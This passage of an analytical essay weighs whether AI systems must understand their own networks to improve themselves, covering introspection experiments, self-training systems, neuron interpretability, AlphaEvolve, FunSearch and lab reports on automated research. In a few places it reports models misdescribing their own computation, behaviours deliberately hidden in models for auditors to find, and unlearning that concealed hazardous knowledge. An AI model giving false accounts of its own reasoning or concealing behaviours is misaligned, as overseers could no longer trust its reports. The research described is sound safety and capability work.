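The disturbance leaves a trace that later layers carry forward, to some extent even in a network with random weights, so the model mainly has to learn to report a signal that is already easy to read. Its accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when Rubin and colleagues injected a disturbance of the same strength at the seventh layer. Success at this task is therefore little evidence of whether the model could describe its ordinary computation. The ability could help detect faults, but it would not identify the weights responsible or how to repair them.

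### What models can report

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives a better idea of how much of its own processing a model can report. It uses a tool called the Jacobian lens, which finds, for each word in the vocabulary, the activation pattern that makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. The full paper by Gurnee and colleagues, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculates these patterns by averaging the same kind of gradients that training uses over a thousand prompts.

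Anthropic calls the collection of patterns the J-space. When Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers "8", and the pattern for "spider" appears partway through its processing, though the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6". In another test, they asked Claude to think of a sport and replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby". Claude then reported that it had been thinking of rugby, so its report depended on the contents of the J-space.

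But Anthropic found that the J-space holds only a few dozen concepts at once and makes up under 10% of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed its contents, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled facts from a passage, but its multi-step reasoning almost disappeared. In another test, Claude read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French but continued it in fluent Spanish. These results suggest that much of what the model does well relies on processing it is least able to describe.

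A model asked how it works can give a confident answer that is wrong. In earlier research at Anthropic, a Claude model added 36 and 59 by combining one pathway that estimated the total with another that worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it said it had carried the one, as children are taught to do. Lindsey notes that models can misdescribe their own calculations in this way, and counts a report as introspection only if it depends on the state it describes.

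To redesign a network, a developer needs to know which part limits its performance and what changing that part would do. None of these experiments found a model that could report this about itself. The self-knowledge they found covers the model's likely answers and the concepts it is currently processing. That knowledge might help in choosing training data, since a model that can predict which questions it would get wrong can roughly identify what it needs to be trained on. In the Anthropic study, the useful information about the weights came from the lens, not from asking Claude. An AI system could run the same tool on its own weights or equally on another model's, so being the system under study brings no obvious advantage.

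### Models that train themselves

A system can also change its own weights without any description of what they do. In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT released SEAL, in which a language model writes its own training material. To learn a new passage, it works as follows:

1. The model reads the passage and writes notes on it, such as a list of implications.
2. The system trains the model on the passage and these notes, which changes its weights.
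3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The system rewards the kinds of notes that led to better answers, so the model learns to write more useful ones.

A 7-billion-weight model from the Qwen family answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage alone. Adding the model's own notes raised this to 39.7%, and the notes it wrote after learning from the rewards raised it to 47.0%. The last gain is a small example of a system improving its method of improvement. But notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model with no access to Qwen's weights, raised the score to 46.3%. Self-knowledge therefore can't explain much of the result, since GPT-4.1's notes were nearly as useful as those Qwen had practised writing for itself.

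The model can also choose how to train. On a small set of visual puzzles that the researchers had picked as solvable, a 1-billion-weight Llama model chose the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and how to vary the examples. It succeeded 20% of the time before learning from rewards and 72.5% after. The researchers' hand-designed configurations succeeded every time.

SEAL can't predict how a set of notes will affect the model, so it has to test each one. A test takes 30 to 45 seconds because the system has to train the model and then question it. Training on one passage after another also made the model's answers about earlier passages worse, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A programmer who adds a function to a file can see that the other functions are still there, but training on a new passage adjusts weights that may also store older facts. SEAL can detect the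 damage only by asking the old questions again.

Some systems change weights without training data. Zhang and colleagues mention one, GENOME, which applies mutation and selection directly to small sets of weights that modify a model. They also warn that when models learn from text that models wrote, the text can lose variety over several generations, and the models then lose abilities. Researchers call this model collapse. Although Zhang and colleagues conjecture that lasting self-improvement requires a complete self-description, they point out that a perfect self-model would not prevent model collapse, because the fault is in the data.

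Google's Nested Learning, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues presented in 2025, builds self-modification into the network. It treats a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. In their test system, Hope, some weights change frequently as the network processes text, and others change rarely, which preserves older knowledge. Part of the network also learns how to update itself, so its learning rule is not entirely designed by hand.

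With 1.3 billion weights, Hope averaged 57.2% on a group of language benchmarks, compared with 52.3% for a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Titans, an earlier Google design that also updates a memory as it reads, averaged 56.8%, so Hope's newer features account for little of the gain. The slow weights should reduce forgetting, but these benchmarks don't test a network that has kept changing itself for months. Hope's update rule is also a set of learned numbers, as hard to read as any other weights. The network did not need the understanding of its overall structure that its human designers had.

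### Predicting the effect of an edit

An AI system could in principle write new abilities directly into its weights, without training, if it could predict what each edit would do. In the debate about seed AI and deep learning, one participant expected AI systems to become very good at such predictions, just as they had learned to predict how proteins fold. A sceptic replied that nobody can get the information in a gradient without computing the gradient or doing an equivalent computation, which includes measuring the network's errors on real inputs. Another participant thought prediction might be possible but doubted it would take less computation than ordinary training.

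For small edits, the sceptic has the better argument. If the slopes are g₁, g₂ and so on, and an edit changes the weights by Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on, the loss changes by approximately

g₁Δ₁ + g₂Δ₂ + …

Once backpropagation has found the slopes, this sum predicts the effect of any small enough edit on the same examples. A learned predictor would have to use less compute than backpropagation, which takes only about as much as three runs of the model.

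The sum becomes unreliable for large edits, such as adding a new circuit. But a system can test a large edit by running the modified network on a few thousand examples, which takes very little compute compared with training it. By contrast, a quick prediction of a protein's structure saves a great deal of work, because finding a single structure by experiment can take months. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to make these predictions from well over 100,000 known structures.

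Prediction could still help with large edits by narrowing the search. There are too many possible circuits to test them all, and a predictor that picked out promising ones would raise p, the share of candidates that help, even if it took as long to run as a test. Predicting the outcome of a full training run could save even more time, because the run itself may take months.

The sceptic's argument is also too strong if it means that a system must always do the full computation for each new network. In 2021, Boris Knyazev and colleagues trained a network to predict the weights of other networks from a description of their architecture. In under a second, it produced all 24 million weights of an image classifier with a design it had not trained on. The classifier sorted images into ten categories with about 60% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing and over 90% for normal training. The network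 that predicted the weights had itself been trained by gradient descent on a million architectures, so much of the computation had happened earlier. Nobody has shown that this kind of prediction can improve a model that ordinary training has already made very good.

### How opaque networks have to be

All of this might change if networks were easier to read, and some evidence suggests they could be. In 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Leo Gao trained small transformers with almost all of their weights forced to zero, so that each unit connected to only a few others. The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with the same loss. One circuit, simple enough to draw in full on a sheet of paper, closes a quotation in a line of Python. It detects the opening mark, classifies it as single or double, and copies that type to the end of the quotation.

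These legible, sparse networks take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary ones of equal ability. In the earlier illustration, with c = 1, e = 9 and p = 0.05, an improvement took 200 units. If evaluation mainly consists of training runs and each takes 100 times as much computation, e rises to 900. Even if the developer then understood the network so well that every candidate helped, an improvement would take 901 units. Such networks make more sense as small models to study, in the hope that the lessons carry over to ordinary ones.

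Ordinary networks may also be less tangled than researchers had believed. Much of the pessimism about reading them arose because individual neurons, the units inside a network, can respond to unrelated inputs. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Researchers therefore trained additional networks, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts.

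Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, presents the working hypothesis that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata re-examined InceptionV1, the image model behind much of the early evidence. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. In a version with the same size and training data, but with ordinary architectural improvements that help deep networks learn, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. The improvements made the neurons interpretable as a side effect, apparently without the drawback of sparse weights. Cammarata also believes that people can now understand most neurons in language models with up to trillions of weights.

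Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders. In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. When they kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of one Qwen model at each layer and token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

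In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for the author of a Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper, although its activations alone look like a mixture of unrelated concepts. In about 99% or more of the cases they sampled, a neuron did not add two unrelated concepts at once. Changing a fact usually required changes to many neurons, but most of these represented related concepts, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

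This optimism may not hold equally for models of every size. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold, so a reader has more to follow. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the methods work on those laboratories' unpublished architectures.

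Labeling the neurons would leave far less to read than the raw weights. A model with 70 billion weights might have 80 layers of 28,672 neurons, or about 2.3 million neurons in all. At 20 tokens per label, the list would fill 46 context windows of a million tokens each, compared with 70,000 for the weights at one token each. An agent could also search the labels for the few it needed, as it does with function names in a scaffold. But the list would omit how the neurons affect each other, which a reader would need to know to predict the result of an edit.

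A full account of those interactions seems some way off. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of breaking networks down into parts and explaining how they fit together, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team now concentrates on uses that could help safety work within about 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

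Partial reading is already useful for comparing two versions of a network. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron in a model before and after further training, which helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in the model. The study also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. These models did badly on tests of that knowledge, but most of the training methods appeared to have hidden it without removing it, and examining the neurons helped to show how. An AI system that trained its own successor could use such a comparison to find side effects that its tests had missed, though it would still have to run the training first.

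## Discoveries made by analysis and discoveries made by search

Even a partial understanding of networks could speed up their improvement if it led to better components. A component might be part of the architecture, the rule that adjusts the weights during training, or the code that runs the network on a chip. Researchers can find better components by analysis, working out how a network does something and using that knowledge to design a component, or by search, trying many variants and keeping those that perform best in tests. Papers often present a discovery and its explanation together, so readers need to check which came first.

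### From induction heads to H3 and Hyena

A transformer uses units called attention heads to combine information from different parts of a text. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. If a text has already mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", an induction head helps the model predict "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs". Olsson and colleagues argued that these heads account for most of a transformer's ability to learn from its context.

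Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons. State space models avoid this by carrying forward a summary of fixed size, but in 2022 they were worse at modelling language. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two small artificial tasks from the research on induction heads to find out why. In one, the model has to recall which token came after a special marker. In the other, called associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then the key "a", and has to answer "2". Two-layer models scored as follows:

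| Model | Recall after a marker | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

From the older models' failures, Fu and colleagues concluded that they lacked two abilities: remembering a token that follows a particular event, and comparing tokens from different places. They designed the H3 layer to supply both:

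output = Q × memory(shift(K) × V)

Q, K and V are three learned versions of the input, and the shift moves K along by one position. Suppose the text contains "a 3" and later another "a". When the model reaches "3", the shifted K indicates that the previous token was "a", so multiplying it by V stores "3" in the memory. The memory carries "3" forward, and multiplying by Q outputs it only when the current token is "a" again.

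The design also helped with real text. Fu and colleagues trained models with about 125 million weights and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model is less uncertain about the next token. H3 reached 21.0, closing most of the gap between the older state space models, at 24.0 and 24.9, and a transformer, at 20.6. In this case, the understanding clearly came before the design.

A version of H3 with two attention layers scored 19.6, better than the transformer. Gated State Spaces, the older design that had failed the artificial tasks, reached 19.8 when it also had two attention layers. The analysis was right about what was missing, but two layers of attention, an existing component, supplied it almost as well as the new design did.

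In February 2023, Michael Poli and colleagues released Hyena, which extended H3 into a longer chain of similar operations. They used harder recall tasks to compare designs, and Hyena matched a transformer's quality with 20% less training computation on texts of about 2,000 tokens. Later that year, *Zoology* found that the artificial tasks had been too easy. Architectures of this kind could solve them perfectly and still be much worse than attention at recalling information from real text. This weakness accounted for 82% of the remaining gap in perplexity. The explanation was correct but incomplete, and only measurements on real text showed how much it left out.

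H3 influenced Mamba, a widely used state space architecture, and a descendant of Hyena became the basis of Evo, a model of DNA. Neither H3 nor Hyena replaced attention in the largest language models, though some of those models now mix attention with cheaper layers.

### Attention sinks and two versions of a gate

An attention head gives every token it can attend to a positive weight, and the weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to contribute cannot set them all to zero. Many heads instead learn to put most of their weight on a token that carries little information, usually the first one in the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

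Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, encountered this behaviour while working on a practical problem at the chip company Qualcomm. Quantization stores a network's numbers with fewer bits, so the network needs less memory and computation to run. A few extremely large activations can make the quantized network inaccurate, because a scale coarse enough to include them rounds the ordinary values away. In the language model BERT, over 97% of these outliers were at full stops, commas and the markers that separate sentences.

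Bondarenko and colleagues found that the heads involved put nearly all their weight on these tokens, whose contribution training had reduced to almost nothing. This effectively switched the heads off. But the softmax function, which turns a head's scores into weights, never gives a weight of exactly zero. With two tokens, a weight of 1% requires a gap of about 4.6 between their scores, a weight of 0.01% requires about 9.2, and zero would require an infinite gap. Training therefore kept pushing the gaps wider, which produced the outliers.

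This explanation implied that heads would stop producing outliers if they had another way to do nothing. Bondarenko and colleagues tried two such methods. The first stretched the range of the attention weights slightly below zero and cut off the negative part, so that a weight could be exactly zero. In BERT, this reduced the largest activation from 735 to 20. When both models were quantized to 8 bits, the modified one had a perplexity of 4.55, compared with 1,294 for the original. Stretching only the top of the range, which doesn't allow exact zeros, left the outliers in place, as the explanation implies. The second method was gated attention, in which a small learned unit multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1.

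The gate that large language models later adopted has a different history. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, pointed out that many architectures already had gates but that researchers had rarely isolated their effects. The team, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen group, compared more than 30 variants on models with up to 15 billion weights. Some of the results were:

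| Gate | Perplexity | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% |
| On the head's output, separate for each head | 5.761 | 4.8% |
| On the head's output, shared by all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% |
| On the values, before the head combines them | 5.820 | 29.7% |
| On the head's output, same for every input | 5.917 | 36.4% |
| On the head's output, never below 0.5 | 5.900 | 45.1% |

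Qiu and colleagues found the best gate by comparing options, then ran more experiments to explain why it worked. They attribute the gain partly to an extra non-linear step and partly to the gate shutting off irrelevant information, which also removes the attention sinks. They describe Bondarenko and colleagues' work as the closest to their own, so the earlier analysis may have influenced what they tried. But the idea that research on attention sinks led to the gate fits the 2023 version much better than the 2025 one.

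Removing the sinks may not be the main reason the 2025 gate works. The gate shared by all heads reduced attention on the first token by only a little over a third, yet it brought 85% of the improvement in perplexity. The benefit was clearer on long texts. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on RULER, a test of long-context ability, and the ungated model scored 31.7. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), this evidence stops well short of the context lengths that companies now offer.

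The measurements were good enough for Alibaba to put the gate into Qwen3-Next before anybody had a full explanation of it. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, call the original explanation "largely phenomenological". They propose a mathematical one, in which sinks create a dominant pattern in a layer's output and the gate shrinks that pattern. A survey from April 2026, *Attention Sink in Transformers*, also describes the gate's effect during training as poorly understood.

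### Analysis that led to training changes in 2026

Later research on sinks has given a clearer idea of why a gate can replace them. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that a sink already works as a gate. If the sink token contributes nothing and takes a share s of the attention, the head's output is

(1 − s) × (its output if it ignored the sink)

A head that puts 90% of its attention on the sink contributes a tenth of what it otherwise would. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that adding a gate removes the sinks only if the gate responds to what the model is currently processing. A fixed gate, or one that depends only on a token's position, leaves them in place. This makes sense if sinks let a head adjust how much it contributes depending on the context, since a fixed gate can't do that.

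Some 2026 papers used such findings to change how they train models. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* proposes a training method that accounts for sinks to prevent "head collapse", where only some of the heads do useful work. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* adds the gate specifically to reduce sinks. In both cases the understanding came before the change, though the second paper used an existing component.

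*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) studies the very large activations that often accompany sinks and uses its findings to modify fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Across five benchmarks, two versions of the method raised the average score of a 4-billion-weight Qwen model from 73.2 to 73.7 and 73.8. For an 8-billion-weight model, the average rose from 77.8 to 78.5 and 78.0, with slight losses on some benchmarks. Adding gated attention during fine-tuning instead lowered the two models' averages to 69.8 and 71.4. The gate is useful, but it apparently has to be present when a model is first trained.

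These cases show that interpretability can suggest improvements to training, which is why some safety researchers worry that it speeds up capabilities. The measurable gain here is about half a point, far less than the gap H3 closed.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, automates the search for better programs. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it, the process works as follows:

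1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs the program and returns one or more scores.
2. AlphaEvolve draws a parent program and a few others from a database of earlier attempts, and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
3. A Gemini model proposes edits to the parent.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program, starting with small tests so that bad candidates fail cheaply.
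5. The new program and its scores go into the database, which favours high scores but also keeps a variety of approaches.

The agents that rewrite their own scaffolds use a similar loop, but AlphaEvolve mostly edits other programs. Some of these programs help train and run Gemini, so improving them can eventually benefit AlphaEvolve too.

One of its early discoveries was a rule for Borg, which assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while most of its processors are idle, which strands the idle processors. For each machine, let x be the share of the free processing power that the job would take and y the share of the free memory. AlphaEvolve found this score:

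score = −(x + y + y/x + x/y)

Borg gives priority to the machine with the highest score. If a job would take half of the processing power and half of the memory on one machine, the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. If it would take 20% of the processing power and 80% of the memory on another, the score is −(0.2 + 0.8 + 4 + 0.25) = −5.25. The last two terms are the ratios of memory to processing power and of processing power to memory. They penalise an unbalanced fit, so Borg avoids using up one resource while leaving the other idle. In Google's measurements, the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.

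Google chose this rule over a network trained with deep reinforcement learning. Novikov and colleagues say that the code performed better and was also easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. Those qualities matter in a system that a whole company depends on. But because the code performed better, the decision doesn't show how much performance Google would have given up for readability.

AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller pieces in an important part of Gemini's training code. This made that part 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. By these figures, that part took up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Ten successive savings of 1% would cut training time by just under 10%. The greater benefit may have been the engineering time saved, since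 the work took days instead of the usual months.

Novikov and colleagues say the gains so far are moderate and take months to feed back into the next version of AlphaEvolve. This is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, but it is slow.

Readable code was not always necessary. AlphaEvolve also edited code that a compiler had generated for a transformer's attention calculation. Engineers normally use this code for debugging and don't edit it directly. The compiler had already optimised it heavily, but AlphaEvolve still made the main calculation 32% faster. Tests on random inputs checked each candidate, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. A precise evaluator can apparently make up for code that is fairly hard to read, although compiler output is still much easier to interpret than a file of weights.

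Google DeepMind's progress report *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) says the system has become a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, describes one circuit as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of chips. Engineers relying on their own understanding might never have tried it, or might have rejected it on sight. The report also says AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what a chip should keep in its fast memory, which had previously taken people months. Both examples come from Google, which sells AlphaEvolve. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a limited release to Google Cloud customers in December 2025, and general availability followed in July 2026.

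The search still depends on people who understand the problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that the experts spent many months working out what to ask for. They had to discover hidden constraints and choose scores that led towards valid solutions. Their work raises p, the share of candidates that help, in the formula (c + e) / p. It requires knowledge of the task, not of the model that writes the code.

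Other groups have built their own versions of AlphaEvolve's method. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists three, and a fourth, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. Outsiders were able to reproduce much of AlphaEvolve's performance from a clear description of the loop, without Google's code.

### Reading a discovered program

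FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, provides the clearest case of a readable result helping with the next step. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied it to the cap set problem in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. A cap set is a collection of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, with no three points in a line. Mathematicians want to know how fast the largest cap set grows with the number of dimensions, n. For large n, it has roughly Cⁿ points, but the exact value of C is unknown.

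Researchers can raise the lower bound on C by finding an admissible set, a collection of vectors that describes how to combine small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch built these sets one vector at a time. People wrote the procedure that added vectors and checked them against the rules, while the language model wrote only a short function that determined which vector to try next. The best function produced a complete admissible set in 12 dimensions, which raised the known lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

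The researchers then read the function and noticed that it treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three. They checked the set and found that rotating the coordinates within any group left the set unchanged. There are 3⁴ = 81 combinations of these rotations, so choosing one vector can determine up to 80 others. They restricted FunSearch to sets with this kind of symmetry, which made the search space much smaller and let it work in up to 24 dimensions.

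| Stage | Lower bound on C |
|---|---|
| Before FunSearch | 2.2180 |
| First discovered program | 2.2184 |
| Symmetric set in 15 dimensions | 2.2195 |
| Symmetric set in 24 dimensions | 2.2202 |

Over 80% of the total improvement came after people had read the program. The set in 24 dimensions contains 237,984 vectors, and the symmetry would have been much harder to notice in a list like that than in a few lines of code. Nobody ran the unrestricted search for longer to see how far it would get, but Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that the restriction let the search reach significantly higher dimensions.

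The programs were readable partly because FunSearch favoured shorter ones when building its prompts, and because the language model had learned from code written by people. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think the model used little of the context about the problem and served mainly as a source of varied programs. The search took about a million samples, and the insight came from the people who read the programs.

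This is good evidence that people can learn from the result of a search and use what they learn to narrow the next one. It is less direct evidence about recursive self-improvement, because the program solved a mathematical problem and wasn't part of an AI system. Reading the program may also be more useful for a problem with an exact symmetry than for most engineering problems.

### Optimizers as programs and as networks

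An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Researchers at Google searched for better optimizers in two forms, short programs and trained networks.

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) used evolutionary search over programs to find Lion. For each weight, Lion keeps a running average m of past gradients and combines it with the current gradient g:

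change = −step size × sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

If m = 0.5 and g = −1, the sum 0.9m + 0.1g is 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35. Because the sum is positive, Lion lowers the weight by one step, and it would lower it by the same amount if the sum were 35. It then updates m to 0.99m + 0.01g. In practice, Lion also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The search originally found a longer program, but the researchers could read it, so they were able to simplify it by removing parts that made no useful difference.

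VeLO is a neural network that trains other networks. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (*VeLO*, 2022) trained it on a wide range of small machine-learning tasks, rewarding it when the networks it trained reached a low loss. This took about 4,000 TPU-months, equivalent to running one of Google's AI chips for over 300 years. They reported that VeLO trained networks at least four times as fast as a well-tuned version of Adam, the standard optimizer, on half of their test tasks, and more than 16 times as fast on 14% of them.

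A second group could not confirm that advantage. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) tested VeLO on an independent benchmark and found that it was no faster than competing optimizers and did not reliably produce better results. VeLO must also be given the number of training steps in advance, and it performs badly if that number is poorly chosen.

People have used Lion more widely. Google put it into production in its advertising system, and MosaicML trained its MPT language models with it. In 2023, Lizhang Chen and colleagues proved that Lion reduces the loss while keeping every weight within a fixed limit, and used the proof to derive a family of related optimizers. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, says that Lion's readable rule makes it easier to analyse, implement and compare with hand-designed optimizers.

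Legibility is only one possible reason for this success. Lion uses less memory than Adam because it stores one running average for each weight instead of two, an advantage that *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) emphasises. For a model with 70 billion weights, at 4 bytes per number, that saves 280 gigabytes. Lion also takes only a few lines of code, uses less computation per step, and works without being given the length of the training run. A black box with the same advantages might have been just as popular with engineers, though theorists could hardly have proved the same things about it.

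Lion did not replace Adam either. AdamW, a variant of Adam, remained the usual choice for language models, and Muon, the optimizer whose use has grown the most since then, was designed by people. A rule found on small tasks may not work as well in full-scale training, a problem that *Navigating LLM Valley* raises and that applies to both Lion and VeLO.

An opaque design did better in the case of a learned reinforcement-learning rule. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network to decide how an agent should learn from rewards. Researchers normally design such rules by hand, with a formula for estimating future rewards. The team let a population of agents play games and adjusted the network so that agents using its rule scored higher.

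Oh and colleagues called the resulting rule Disco57 because it came from 57 Atari games. It outperformed the existing hand-designed rules on those games and also did well on games it had not encountered. When they repeated the process with 103 environments, the new rule did even better on most other tests. They improved the rule by giving the search more varied experience, without having to interpret the network.

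Oh and colleagues studied the network only after it had succeeded, so their understanding of it did not produce the success. They found that it had learned to make its own kinds of predictions, which often changed just before important events such as a large reward. The results are from games, so they don't show whether such a rule would help to train a large language model. But VeLO's weaknesses don't apply to every learned rule, and a learned rule can transfer to new tasks even if it is hard to understand.

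### Missing failures and missing controls

Histories like these can't show how efficient analysis and search are, because people mostly remember the successes. Suppose researchers tried 20 analyses and 2,000 searches, and each method produced two famous components. The two methods would look equally successful in the histories, although each analysis would have been 100 times as likely to succeed as each search. If each analysis took a year and each search took an hour, search would still have been the faster method.

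Search papers sometimes report enough failures to estimate a success rate. In FunSearch's hardest cap set experiment, only 4 of 140 runs found the record-size set in eight dimensions. Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems, and it matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Nobody has made a comparable count of how many interpretability studies suggested a new component and how many of those components worked. Companies may also keep their best training methods secret, including any that come from automated experiments on training code.

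The cases differ in other ways that affect the outcome. Bondarenko and colleagues wanted to make networks cheaper to run, while Qiu and colleagues wanted better language models and had far more computing power. Lion and VeLO differ in legibility, but also in memory use, training cost and the kind of search that produced them, so we cannot attribute the difference in their adoption to any one of these factors.

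AlphaEvolve's ablations come closer to a controlled test. Novikov and colleagues ran the same search on two mathematical tasks with and without background information in its prompts, such as instructions, equations and relevant papers. They ran each version three times. Without the background, the results were clearly worse for the same amount of computation. This shows that describing the problem can speed up a search, but the description concerned mathematics, not the workings of a network. To test the value of interpretability, researchers could have AlphaEvolve search for a better attention layer with and without the findings about attention sinks in its prompt.

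## Automated AI research inside the laboratories

Analysis and search both need experiments, and an AI company can run only as many as its chips allow. A company that already has more ideas than it can test might gain little from understanding its networks better. AI systems now do much of the work in the leading laboratories, so the laboratories' records give some idea of what limits progress in practice. The records are incomplete, and the companies wrote most of them.

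### Recursive improvement as distributed research

Eric Drexler, an engineer who has long written about AI and nanotechnology, writes in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* that specialised tools take over routine parts of AI research one by one, and that researchers combine these tools into automated workflows. Many of the tools are AI systems, so in his account they benefit from the research they speed up. Early theorists instead imagined a single program that rewrites itself, which Drexler calls the "legacy view".

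One of Drexler's examples is automatic differentiation, which calculates gradients. Researchers once had to derive the gradient formulas by hand for every family of models and then code them, which was slow and error-prone. After programs such as Theano began calculating gradients automatically, many more people could train neural networks. In this case, research sped up because people no longer had to understand one of the steps.

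Drexler expects only incremental change from relaxing one bottleneck, but a revolution from removing all of them. If this is right, it matters less whether any one AI understands its own design, because much of the relevant knowledge is in shared code, experiment records and people's memories. Legibility would still help, because each person or tool has to build on what the others produce. However, Drexler describes this process without measuring it, and a single model could still end up doing most of the research.

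### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, the company's Claude models were writing over 80% of the code it merged. In the second quarter, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic warns that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, and it expects that the true gain in March was somewhat lower than its staff estimated.

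OpenAI measured how long its agents run and found that by mid-August 2026 they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). Fortune (2026) described this as more than three days of "research output", but the figure counts running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a useless idea adds as much as one that spends eight hours making a discovery. Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's researchers had more computing power by then, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents.

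OpenAI later estimated how often agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. This is the opposite of what one might expect if agents' success depended on how readable a system is, since the code is readable and the network being trained is not. An agent can monitor a run by watching its error rate and logs, without knowing what any weight does. The coding tasks may also have been harder.

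Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. If clean code cut that spending by 7.5%, close to the reduction in tokens that Trivedi and Schmitt measured, it would save up to about $1,700 per researcher per day. That is a good reason to tidy a codebase, but it doesn't mean the research would go much faster.

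### What self-reports can show

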